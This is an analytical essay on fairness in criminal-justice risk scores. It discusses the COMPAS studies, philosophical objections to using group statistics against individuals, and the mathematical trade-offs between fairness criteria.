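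In health care, researchers can observe something much closer to the true outcome. Hospitals have used predicted medical spending to choose patients for extra care, although the aim is to find the sickest. White patients tend to have higher medical costs than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to treatment. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 variables, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. Regardless of how many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

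The principle of total evidence still holds. Someone who knew exactly how policing varied could use neighbourhood to improve the estimate, by lowering the heavily policed person's score. The mistake is to let a model learn from arrests whether to raise or lower the score. Similarly, a finding that race or nationality improves the prediction of arrest doesn't establish that it improves the prediction of crime.

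### The COMPAS study of 2026

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, go further and argue that making a risk tool fairer need not make it worse at identifying dangerous people. Their evidence is the data that the news organisation ProPublica published during the 2016 dispute over COMPAS. It contains 60,789 COMPAS scores from 1 to 10, divided about equally between the risks of reoffending, violence and missing court.

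They first ask how much higher Black defendants score than otherwise similar people, and use three methods to find out:

- Weighting makes the two groups resemble each other. If Black defendants are younger on average, young Black defendants count for less in the comparison and young defendants of other races count for more.
- Matching compares Black defendants with similar people from other groups and discards anyone who has no close match.
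- A causal forest, a machine-learning method, builds many decision trees that sort people into small sets with similar characteristics, and compares Black and other defendants within each set.

Weighting gave a gap of 19%, matching gave 12% to 18% depending on the matching rule, and the causal forest gave 12%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that being Black causes a higher score. For Hispanic defendants they report a gap of 5% to 9%, although one matching estimate in their appendix is close to 20%.

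Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained a logistic regression on the data as a stand-in for COMPAS, whose exact formula is a trade secret. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The researchers use the inverse ratio, where 1 means equal treatment, and it fell from 0.48 to just under 0.38. They argue that a model built to predict a biased outcome as accurately as possible will rely on traits correlated with being Black.

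Forcing predictions into two labels could have the same effect without any bias. Suppose 60% of people with one profile and 40% of people with another are labeled high risk in the data. A model that must choose the likelier label for each profile will label everyone with the first profile high risk and nobody with the second. This exaggerates any difference between groups, whatever caused it. The finding is a good reason to give judges probabilities instead of labels, but it isn't evidence that arrests are biased.

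### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai next adjusted their models to meet two standards of fairness. Demographic parity requires the tool to label the same share of each group as low risk. Equalised odds requires it to make both kinds of error, false alarms and misses, at the same rate in every group. Under demographic parity, accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for Black defendants and from 82% to 78% for everyone else.

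Critics of arrest data reply that this apparently large loss of accuracy is measured against a biased record, so a model can become less accurate about arrests without becoming less accurate about crime. The logic is sound, and the first example in this section illustrates it. If both groups offend at 30%, replacing scores of 15% and 9% with equal ones makes the tool worse at predicting arrests and better at predicting offences.

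How far it applies to COMPAS is less clear. The appendix sets the models' labels against what happened to 1,244 defendants, 441 of whom had a new arrest. These are the totals for all races, with a separate unadjusted model as the baseline for each standard:

| Model | Labelled high risk | Of these, arrested again | Arrested again but labelled low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted, first baseline | 300 | 210 | 231 |
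| Demographic parity | 23 | 20 | 421 |
| Unadjusted, second baseline | 431 | 290 | 151 |
| Equalised odds | 219 | 180 | 261 |

The demographic parity model reached equality by labelling almost everybody low risk. The number of non-Black defendants labelled high risk fell from 82 to 9, a drop that we would have no reason to expect from a correction for police bias against Black people. Using this model would reduce public safety unless nearly all of the arrests it failed to predict were unconnected with any crime worth preventing.

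The equalised odds model better supports their conclusion. It was right about 944 of the 1,244 defendants, compared with 952 for its baseline, so it lost almost no accuracy even as a predictor of arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite computer science research showing that many different models can usually predict an outcome about equally well, which means a developer can often choose one with a smaller racial gap. But models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. The equalised odds model reduced false alarms from 141 to 39, while the number of people arrested again after a low-risk label rose from 151 to 261. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the harms of each error, as does the choice of a cutoff.

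### What an unexplained gap can prove

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute the gap of 12% to 19% in COMPAS scores mainly to racial bias in arrests. But COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, as they acknowledge, so two defendants who are identical on every input get the same score whatever their race. If Black defendants score higher than "similar" people, the two groups must differ on some input that the comparison left out.

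The most likely candidate is the number of previous arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but the variables in their appendix include sex, year of birth, marital status, language and custody status, and no count of previous arrests. The study by Zilka and colleagues also supports this, since the racial gap was small once they compared people with similar arrest histories. However, they examined other tools in another county.

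A longer arrest record can have more than one cause. Suppose Black defendants in some county average four previous arrests and white defendants average two. Police may have been twice as likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, Black defendants may have offended twice as often, or each may explain part of the difference. All of these would produce the same gap in scores. Weighting, matching and causal forests adjust only for variables in the data, so they can't show why people differ on a variable that is missing.

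If Black defendants are younger on average and an analysis handles age badly, part of the effect of age can also look like an effect of race. ProPublica assumed in its analysis that COMPAS scores change by the same amount with each year of age. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) partly reconstructed COMPAS and concluded that this is wrong. After they removed the curved effect of age, the scores no longer necessarily depended on race. The 2026 methods can handle curved effects better than ProPublica's could, but only for variables they include.

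Cofone and Khern-am-nuai qualify their inference from scores to arrests. They compare their result with an earlier study that found a gap of about 11% in how often courts held Black and white defendants before trial, and call the similarity "not conclusive proof" but "a strong indication". Even "a strong indication" seems too strong, because two gaps can be similar in size for unrelated reasons. They also cite direct evidence of bias in arrests, especially for drugs, and their argument depends much more on that evidence than on the COMPAS estimates.

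They also concede that the remedy could "overcorrect or undercorrect". With recorded rates of 15% and 9%, equal scores are right if both groups offend at 30%. But if the true rates are 30% and 18%, equal scores will overstate the second group's risk relative to the first's, and a court that relies on them will detain some people from the second group in place of more dangerous people from the first.

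## The case that accurate group rates still may not be used against a person

Some philosophers and lawyers would object to using a group's crime rate against one of its members even if crime records showed exactly who had offended. Many accept that an accurate rate changes the probability that a given member has offended, but they argue that what other people did is the wrong kind of reason for searching, detaining or punishing someone.

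American lawyers usually express this objection as a right to be treated as an individual. The Supreme Court has invoked this right for decades, mostly against the government's use of race. Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), complains that the Court has hardly explained what it means. The definition matters for risk scores because some versions of the right would forbid them, while one would require them to use more group data.

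### What the right might protect

Jorgensen rejects the simplest reading, that people have a right to decisions tailored to them. An algorithm can consider dozens of facts about a defendant, so, as Harcourt has stressed, it can tailor a sentence more closely than a judge who works from broad categories. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen adds that tailoring can leave people worse off and conflicts with the principle that the law should apply equally to all.

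A heroin case shows that judges have objected to group statistics because they are not about the individual. A jury convicted Charles Shonubi over the heroin he was carrying when the authorities caught him entering the United States. At sentencing, the trial judge found that he had made eight smuggling trips, and multiplied the amount from the last one by eight to set his sentence. After Shonubi won an appeal, prosecutors came back with figures on what other smugglers using the same method had carried through the same airport. Judge Newman rejected these too, because they described drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi. Statistics on smugglers more similar to him would have had the same defect.

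Several philosophers understand the right as a claim to respect. Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1977 that detaining someone on an actuarial prediction is unjust, however accurate the prediction, because it denies his claim to equal respect. Antony Duff argues that a citizen decides for himself how to act, and that belonging to a high-risk group is only part of the situation in which he decides. In Duff's view, the state may not call him dangerous until his own criminal conduct has made him so. Alec Walen similarly holds that the state owes its citizens a presumption that they will obey the law.

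Jorgensen thinks this is close to the truth, but it offers no protection after a conviction. A person found guilty on ordinary evidence has defeated the presumption by his own conduct, and it would not stop a judge from adding three years to his sentence because of a risk score. Before conviction, the presumption is more demanding than most people realise. A policeman who stops a young man because young men commit a lot of burglaries violates it just as much as one who relies on race, yet few people object when police watch young men more closely than elderly women.

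On a third reading, people have a claim not to bear extra burdens because of their social identity. Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson suggested it in an article on the Shonubi case. Under Jane Bambauer's version, which compares groups, it is objectionable for one group to bear a disproportionate share of the burdens of law enforcement. Barbara Underwood's version compares how a person was treated with how he would have been treated if only his race had been different. She objects to all predictors that people cannot control, because they threaten individual autonomy most.

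The legal scholar Peter Tillers thought this hopelessly idealistic. He argued that everyone carries signs whose meaning other people created. Even a man's own past convictions are informative only because of how others with convictions later behaved, which is also Schauer's point about generalisation. Jorgensen is more sympathetic, but she notes that Underwood's reasoning extends well beyond the identities that the law protects. It also covers being born poor, which nobody chooses, and marriage, which people do choose but which is too important for the state to attach a penalty to. A list of protected identities is therefore not enough, and neither is a bare right to an explanation, which is another reading she considers.

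### A fair share of the burdens

Jorgensen concludes that the right is a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law. The burdens include stops, searches, mistaken convictions and time in jail, and the state must be able to justify them to each person who bears them, not just show that the public is safer on average. If some members of a group commit crimes, the others keep their full claim against extra burdens. She compares this to a familiar objection to adding up welfare across people, that a benefit to one person does not cancel a harm to another.

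She derives three conditions that any predictor used in criminal law must meet:

- Control. People must have a real chance of avoiding the feature, at least if they obey the law.
- Transparency. The public must know that officials use the feature and roughly how, so that people can adjust their behaviour or campaign against its use.
- Burdens. If the predictor imposes extra costs that people cannot avoid, those same people must gain more from its use than they lose.

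The first condition excludes race, sex and age. Jorgensen also excludes postcode, income, education, previous police contact and having acquaintances with arrest records. Some people could change these in theory, but she argues that they often result from injustice, and that using them penalizes the victims of that injustice again. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) lists other facts that can raise a person's score, including financial stress, parental neglect, experience of domestic violence and crimes by friends or family, and a person can do nothing about some of these, such as a father's imprisonment.

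Criminals may respond to transparency by avoiding the predictors and carrying on as before, but Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only if the feature has little to do with the crime and is easy to avoid. If police openly watch for large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, a would-be bomber who stops buying it also gives up an ingredient. Publicity helps innocent buyers too, since they can avoid the suspicion or contest it. A machine-learning model that searches thousands of variables for unexpected patterns does poorly on the transparency condition. If it linked owning a certain phone to a higher rate of rearrest, people who had already bought that phone innocently would come under suspicion.

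Jorgensen's account leaves some room for prediction, which could draw on acts such as buying bomb ingredients or joining a violent organisation. She thinks white-collar crime is the most promising field, because frauds tend to be more predictable and have more victims per offence, and extra scrutiny would be a minor inconvenience for the mostly well-off people it would affect. She sees less value in predicting street crime, because homicides are very hard to predict and a theft does limited harm that money can compensate for. This is the least convincing part of her case, because a serious assault does harm that money can't compensate for, and it is what a judge fears when releasing a defendant.

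Jorgensen's principle also rules out practices that involve no algorithm, such as cash bail. Defendants go home if they can pay a deposit, typically $10,000. Those who stay in jail because they can't pay have a median income of $15,109 a year, so the poor bear a burden that richer defendants facing the same charge avoid. Jorgensen doubts that waiving bail for people with low risk scores would fully solve the problem, because the waivers would go mainly to people without the markers of disadvantage, and the poorer defendants left in jail would have fewer political allies.

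In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera builds on Jorgensen's work to reject all predictive punishment, even if the predictions are fair and accurate. She argues from negative retributivism, the view that the state must never punish people more than they deserve. What someone deserves depends on what he did, not on other people's later crimes.

### How the control condition handles age and sex

Excluding age would make risk scores much less accurate. Jorgensen cites research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) in which a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted rearrest at least as well as COMPAS, which uses up to 137. She admits that the predictors her conditions allow may be too weak to justify using a score at all.

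In the earlier example of a sex-blind risk score, the court jailed women because of what men with similar records had done, which Jorgensen's principle forbids. But if the court adds sex to the model, it raises the men's scores because of a trait they can't change, and her control condition forbids that. The court can meet both requirements only if it stops detaining people based on such predictions, which is roughly the conclusion her argument about street crime leads to anyway.

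Age is easier to defend as a predictor than sex or race, because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that burdens 20-year-olds can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, while the burden of a rule against men always falls on the same people. This is probably part of why the public tolerates the use of age. It doesn't help a 20-year-old who is jailed but would have done nothing wrong if free, because lighter treatment at 60 won't restore the time he lost.

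### Taking more facts into account

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that using accurate group rates is compatible with treating people as individuals. According to Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, he holds that one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment is informed by "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". On this account, a court that knew women with a given record were less dangerous than men with the same record, and ignored it, would fail to treat those women as individuals. So would an official who looked up a defendant's race but ignored his file, because he would have left out most of what he could easily have learned.

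Eidelson objects that this reduces a particular way of wronging someone to a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence. A careless weather forecaster also ignores relevant information, but he doesn't disrespect the thing he is judging. In Eidelson's view, people are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous: they shape their own lives through their choices. Respecting them as individuals requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices they have made and leaving room for them to choose differently in future.

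He illustrates the first requirement with the writer Anthony Walton, who described the indignity of being a mild-mannered English major whom strangers could not tell apart from Willie Horton, a notorious Black criminal. The strangers wronged Walton by ignoring everything he had made of himself. An employer who rejects an applicant over an old conviction, despite clear evidence of rehabilitation, makes the same mistake even when race plays no part in the decision.

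On this account, respect requires considering more information about a person and never requires ignoring relevant facts. A judge could consider a defendant's race without disrespect if she also considered his choices. Eidelson argues that race can even be necessary for understanding those choices. University teachers respond more readily to white students who seek them out, so a Black student with as many mentors as a white student has probably shown more initiative. By the same reasoning, if police watch a group closely, a judge might need to know this to recognise that four arrests of a member indicate fewer offences than four arrests of someone else.

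Eidelson's test gives the same result for race, sex and age, so it can't explain why so many people accept a score that uses age but are outraged by one that uses race. He attributes much of the difference to social convention. Some acts, such as raising a middle finger, are insulting because a society treats them as insults, and a government has reason to take such conventions seriously. But he regards this kind of insult as different from, and less fundamental than, the wrong the Supreme Court claims to have found.

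Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is the right concept. A jailer who wrongly locks someone up violates that person's autonomy, even if he knows exactly who the person is. They focus instead on agency, the capacity to act on one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. Some groups are agents in this sense because their members share plans and act together, but races and sexes are not, so we learn nothing about what someone intends just from knowing he is a man. Their distinction gives a reason to treat membership of a gang that is planning a robbery differently from being male, even if both predict robbery, but no reason to treat sex differently from race.

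### Why a bare statistic does not support a verdict

Courts are especially reluctant to rely on a group rate when they decide what somebody has already done. The standard example is a simplified version of Betty Smith's accident. *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (2020), which Jorgensen published as Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, compares two cases. In the first, the Blue Bus Company owns 90% of the buses in a town, the Green Bus Company owns the rest, and a bus of unknown colour injures a pedestrian. In the second, the companies own equal numbers of buses, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the bus was blue. Most people would hold the Blue Bus Company liable in the second case but not in the first, although the bus is more likely to have been blue in the first.

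So the chance of error can't be the only problem with the fleet figures. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain the difference between the witness and the figures by what they call sensitivity. If the bus had been green, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 90% of the fleet. They connect sensitivity to incentives. A company that has to pay whenever its market share is large enough gains nothing by training its drivers, and a man has less reason to obey the law if a court would convict him on his group's crime rate.

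Jorgensen emphasises resilience instead. A belief is resilient if new information is unlikely to overturn it. One photograph of a green bus at the scene would overturn the case built on market share, and nothing about the accident supports that case. She holds that the more an official's action will harm someone, the more resilient the official's confidence must be. A statistic could therefore justify a second look at a file but be far too fragile to justify a prison sentence. But a photograph would also discredit the witness, so resilience alone does not clearly separate the two cases.

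The problem also arises with sex. Suppose a man and a woman were alone in a house with a victim, one of them was certainly the killer, and men commit 90% of such killings. No court would convict the man on that basis, but many people who would be appalled by the conviction don't object to a bail score that counts his sex.

This contrast limits how far the bus case applies to risk scores. A trial court decides what happened, and in principle there is evidence that traces back to the event. A judge setting bail has to predict what the defendant will do, which no one can have witnessed. She can insist on evidence about him, such as a threat he made last week, but she still has to judge how often people carry out such threats. The objection to bare statistics is therefore strong when group rates are used to prove guilt and weaker when they are used to predict, unless one holds, as Dworkin did,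 that the state should not detain people on the basis of predictions.

### Moral stakes and what one may believe

Some philosophers think the official already goes wrong in forming the belief, before acting on it. Their thesis, moral encroachment, is that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence is needed to justify it. The usual example is the woman at the Cosmos Club who mistook John Hope Franklin for an attendant. Her evidence would have been strong if staff and members had dressed alike and 95% of the Black men in the club had been staff.

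Bolinger's version is the most exact. It concerns acceptance, by which she means taking something for granted and no longer considering the alternative. She argues that one may accept a claim on probable evidence only if being certain of it would make no difference to what it is best to do. Say that giving the ticket to an attendant is worth 1 point to the woman for the time it saves, insulting a member costs 50 points, and finding the cloakroom herself is worth 0. If she were certain that the man was an attendant, handing him the ticket would be best. At 95%, its expected value is

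0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55

so she should find the cloakroom herself. Because certainty would change the best action, she may not take it for granted that he is staff. With these numbers, the assumption would pass this test only if its probability were above 98%.

The harm to Franklin counts whether or not the woman cares about it. A bribe for believing that he is staff would not count, because it is unrelated to what happens when she acts on the belief. Bolinger also counts effects on later decisions, since someone who has accepted a claim stops looking for evidence against it. She thinks even a very high probability is often not enough, because one needs evidence that justifies dismissing the possibility of error, and a generalisation about a group rarely does.

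The size of the penalty needs a defence, since one lost minute and one awkward mistake may seem about equally trivial. Bolinger replies that mistakes based on demographic generalisations repeatedly fall on the same people and add up to a serious wrong. The club guests' assumption is wrong one time in twenty overall, but it is wrong every time they apply it to a Black member.

Sarah Moss and Rima Basu reach similar conclusions by other routes. Moss argues in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* that degrees of belief can be knowledge, just as full beliefs can. On her account of profiling, people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to the generalisation. A statistic can't rule that possibility out, so someone who relies on it doesn't know even that the person is probably guilty. Critics doubt that there is any such general duty, and Moss has since published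 a paper called *How to Do Without Encroachment* (2024). Basu holds that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. On her view, a guest who concluded that Franklin was an attendant would have wronged him even if she had said nothing and kept the ticket in her bag.

The difference between Bolinger and Moss matters for risk scores. A judge who thinks that a defendant has a 45% chance of a new arrest hasn't accepted that he will offend. Bolinger's argument applies when the judge labels him "dangerous" and stops considering the 55% chance that he won't be arrested again. Moss's argument can apply to the 45% estimate itself.

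Moral encroachment does have an advantage when the predictor is age or sex, because it depends on how much harm a mistake would do, not on whether anyone chose the trait. A bus driver who assumes that a white-haired passenger qualifies for a pensioner's fare risks very little harm. A visitor who assumes that a woman in a law firm is a secretary adds to a long series of similar mistakes, and this seems objectionable for the same reason as the assumption about Franklin. On this approach, the same trait can be an acceptable basis for one belief but not for another.

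### Gendler's dilemma

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler pointed out that refusing to think about group rates can lead to mistaken judgments. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) begins with an exercise from a CIA training manual. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter, in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Most people put the chance that the fighter was Cambodian well above 50%. But out of 100 fighters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian, so the chance is 12 in 29, or 41%. The witness to the blue bus would be just as unreliable in a town where only 15% of buses were blue, so a court that always ignored fleet sizes would sometimes hold the less likely company liable.

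People ignore base rates when race is involved. Gendler describes experiments in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people whether it was acceptable for insurers to charge more in districts with more claims. Many said it was until they learned that the high-risk districts had a different racial make-up. They then objected to using the same figures to set prices, and liberals objected most strongly.

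Gendler thinks that remembering the figures has drawbacks too. In studies by Jennifer Richeson and colleagues, white students spoke politely with either a Black or a white experimenter and then named the ink colours of printed colour words, a standard test of self-control. They did worse after speaking with the Black experimenter, especially if an earlier test had shown that they readily associated Black people with negative words. Gendler infers that they had used up mental effort suppressing associations they disapproved of. In her view, someone who rejects racism in a society shaped by it must either ignore relevant information or keep working against its effects, and she concludes that it seems "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

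The conclusion about action is too strong. Gendler claims that, as long as crime rates differ between races, a perfectly rational decision-maker will behave differently towards members of different races. But a difference in probability changes the best action only if the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. In the town where 0.4% of group A and 0.1% of group B commit burglary, a sensible policeman who passes a stranger from either group leaves him alone. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* also replies to Gendler with "good news", based on the idea that forming an opinion risks different kinds of error.

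Some decisions do lie near such a point, and there the conflict is real. Gendler quotes a calculation that courts could reduce crime by convicting members of a higher-crime minority on less evidence, but would also convict more innocent people from that minority. Amy Farmer and Dek Terrell estimate that removing racial inequality from wrongful convictions would lead to about 1,900 more murders a year in the United States. The figure depends on their model's assumptions, but even someone who believed it would probably refuse to set a lower standard of proof for Black defendants. Few people would accept a lower standard for men either, although the argument from accuracy is the same.

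Gendler says her dilemma arises whenever people disavow a common way of classifying one another. It therefore applies to sex wherever people reject sexist associations. It applies less to age and crime, since few people feel a need to suppress the thought that a man of 20 is more likely to start a fight than a man of 70.

### Whether the fault is in the belief or the act

Philosophie.ch (2022) describes competing views of the Cosmos Club case. On what it calls the action view, the woman should believe that Franklin is staff but should not act on that belief. Pragmatists say the belief is rational but morally wrong. Others think the belief is irrational, either because statistics never justify an outright belief about one person or because of the moral stakes.

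The main argument for the action view is that evidence concerns what is true, and the harm a mistake would do doesn't change what is true. Suppose a novelist and a judge read the same file on a defendant, the novelist out of curiosity and the judge to decide his sentence. If moral encroachment is right, the novelist may be justified in believing that the defendant will offend again while the judge, with the same evidence, is not. Defenders of the action view find it more natural to say that both should expect the same thing, but only the judge needs a stronger reason before acting, because only she can harm him.

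In *Morality Does Not Encroach*, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) argue from general principles about how justified beliefs fit together that it is implausible that moral and epistemic demands always agree. Conflict could arise because harmless beliefs can together imply a harmful one. A guest might believe that everyone in the east room tonight is staff and that the man by the window is in the east room. If the stakes rule out only the belief that he is staff, she is justified in believing both premises but not what obviously follows from them.

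*Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* considers racial generalisations for which high moral stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify rather than harder. For example, suppose that doctors often undertreat pain in patients from a certain group. A nurse who wrongly doubts that such a patient is in pain leaves him to suffer, so moral encroachment might let her accept weaker evidence than usual that he is in pain. A defender of moral encroachment could accept this result, but it means that the thesis does not always protect people against reasoning from race.

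For public bodies, the action view is the more useful one because it applies directly to searches and detention, whatever the officials believe. It also fits what people say about age and sex. Hardly anyone disputes that young men commit more violence than old women. A council wrongs nobody by using this fact to decide whom its evening sports programme should serve, but a judge who relied on it to find a young man guilty of an assault would wrong him, even if the figures were accurate.

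## The case for using group membership to equalise errors

Some critics of risk scores want courts to make more use of group membership because they are concerned about who bears a tool's mistakes. If a tool wrongly labels harmless people as dangerous more often in one group than in another, these critics would let it take group membership into account to make such mistakes equally common in both. The idea became prominent through the 2016 dispute over COMPAS.

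### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2014 Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old in Florida, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total, tried to ride them, and dropped them when a woman ran after them. Borden faced charges of burglary and petty theft. The previous summer, police had arrested Vernon Prater, 41, for shoplifting tools worth $86.35. Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden had only juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS gave Borden, who is Black, a score of 8 out of 10 and Prater, who is white, a score of 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

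Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for ProPublica, used the two cases to introduce a larger accusation, that COMPAS was biased against Black people. The pair alone can't show that, because age could explain much of the difference in their scores. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, even with the same criminal history. The evidence for the accusation was a comparison of scores with new arrests over two years for 7,214 defendants of all races in Broward County. These are the counts for Black and white defendants:

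| Outcome and label | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

"Higher risk" here means a score from 5 to 10, which covers the tool's medium and high categories. The false positive rate was 44.85% for Black defendants (805 of the 1,795 with no new arrest) and 23.45% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool labelled low risk, was 27.99% for Black defendants and 47.72% for white defendants. COMPAS's errors therefore tended to overstate the risk of Black defendants and understate that of white defendants.

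Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong comparison. A judge sees the label and wants to know how often people with that label are arrested again. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants labelled higher-risk were arrested again, compared with 59% of white defendants with the same label. The label meant much the same thing for both groups, so Northpointe denied that the tool was biased.

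This defence works for race but not for sex. Among defendants labelled high risk, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, so the label overstated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

An error in ProPublica's data also affects Northpointe's figures more than ProPublica's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data set included too many people with a new arrest, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this has little effect on either error rate. The false positive rate, for example, is calculated only among people with no new arrest, so the extra people don't affect it. But if the error rates stay exactly as ProPublica reported them, the share of defendants rated higher-risk who were arrested again falls from 61% to about 52% across all races.

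A difference in false positive rates matters to defendants when a high-risk label leads to a heavier penalty. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers a policy that gives the minimum penalty to everyone labelled low risk and the maximum to everyone labelled high risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates. With penalties of one and three years, and the rates that ProPublica found, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

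### Why both sides' figures can be right

ProPublica counted mistakes as a share of everyone with no new arrest, and Northpointe as a share of everyone with the label. Chouldechova showed that the group's base rate ties these two shares together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- p is the group's base rate, here the recorded rate of new arrests.
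- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who have a new arrest.

An example with 1,000 people shows where the formula comes from. The base rate is 50%, so 500 people have a new arrest. With an FNR of 0.4, the tool correctly labels 60% of them, or 300. With a PPV of 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone with the label, so another 200 people are labelled wrongly. These 200 are among the 500 people with no new arrest, which makes the false positive rate 40%.

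In a second group of 1,000, the base rate is 30%. The tool catches 180 of the 300 people with a new arrest and wrongly labels another 120. Those 120 come from a larger pool of 700 people with no new arrest, so the false positive rate is only 17%. The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of people with a new arrest, but people with no new arrest are more than twice as likely to be labelled if they belong to the first group.

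A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 74% of that group's new arrests. An imperfect tool that correctly flags anyone can match at most two of the three measures across the groups unless their base rates are equal.

In the Broward data, the recorded rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, at the levels ProPublica found for all defendants together, the identity would still give false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore appear in any tool with this PPV and FNR for both groups. The gap also remains at a higher cutoff, which some critics thought ProPublica should have used. When ProPublica counted only the high category, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants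 to be wrongly labelled high risk.

### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns a tool that divides people into two classes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They consider three conditions that a fair score might meet:

- Calibration within groups: each score matches the actual rate in both groups.
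- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate or if prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, and suppose that both are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

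p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p has to be the same too. The only way out is for y to be 1 and x to be 0, which means that everyone with the outcome scores 100% and everyone without it scores 0%.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. The result applies to any two groups, including men and women or the young and the old. It also applies to any method of assigning probabilities, so a court that replaced COMPAS with judges' intuitive estimates of risk would face the same conflict.

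Better prediction narrows the gap between the groups' false positive rates. Suppose the base rates are 50% in one group and 30% in the other. Raising the positive predictive value from 60% to 90% and cutting the false negative rate from 40% to 10% lowers the false positive rate from 40% to 10% in the first group and from 17% to 4% in the second. Current tools are far less accurate than that.

The base rates in both results are the rates of whatever outcome the data record. If two groups offend equally often but police arrest one of them more, it may still be possible to equalise errors about offending, but equalising errors about arrest will conflict with calibration. Neither result shows whether a difference in arrest rates comes from policing or from a real difference in behaviour.

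### How a court could equalise errors

The best-known standard for correcting the imbalance is equalised odds, or equal false positive and false negative rates. Imagine a court with 1,000 defendants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and accurate estimates of everyone's risk of a new arrest:

| Estimated risk | Members of A | Members of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 600 |
| 40% | 350 | 300 |
| 60% | 350 | 100 |
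| 80% | 150 | 0 |

The base rate is 50% in A and 30% in B. A court that detains everyone above 50% makes very unequal errors, and it can bring them together by moving the cutoff for either group:

| Cutoffs | FPR in A | FPR in B | FNR in A | FNR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both | 34% | 6% | 34% | 80% |
| 70% for A, 50% for B | 6% | 6% | 76% | 80% |
| 50% for A, 30% for B | 34% | 31% | 34% | 40% |

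Raising A's cutoff frees 350 people, of whom 210 would be arrested again and 140 would not. Lowering B's cutoff makes the errors almost as equal, but it frees no one in A and jails another 300 members of B, including 180 who would not be arrested again if released. Since equalised odds permits either change, its supporters need a further reason to choose the more lenient one.

Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, distinguish separate cutoffs from separate racial "tracks", another way of using group membership. With tracks, a developer would in effect build a different model for each group, as Northpointe did for women.

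Developers can also intervene earlier. The criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues discuss corrections to the data before training, to the training itself and to the results afterwards. Instead of minimising prediction error alone, an adjusted fitting procedure might minimise

prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' false positive rates)

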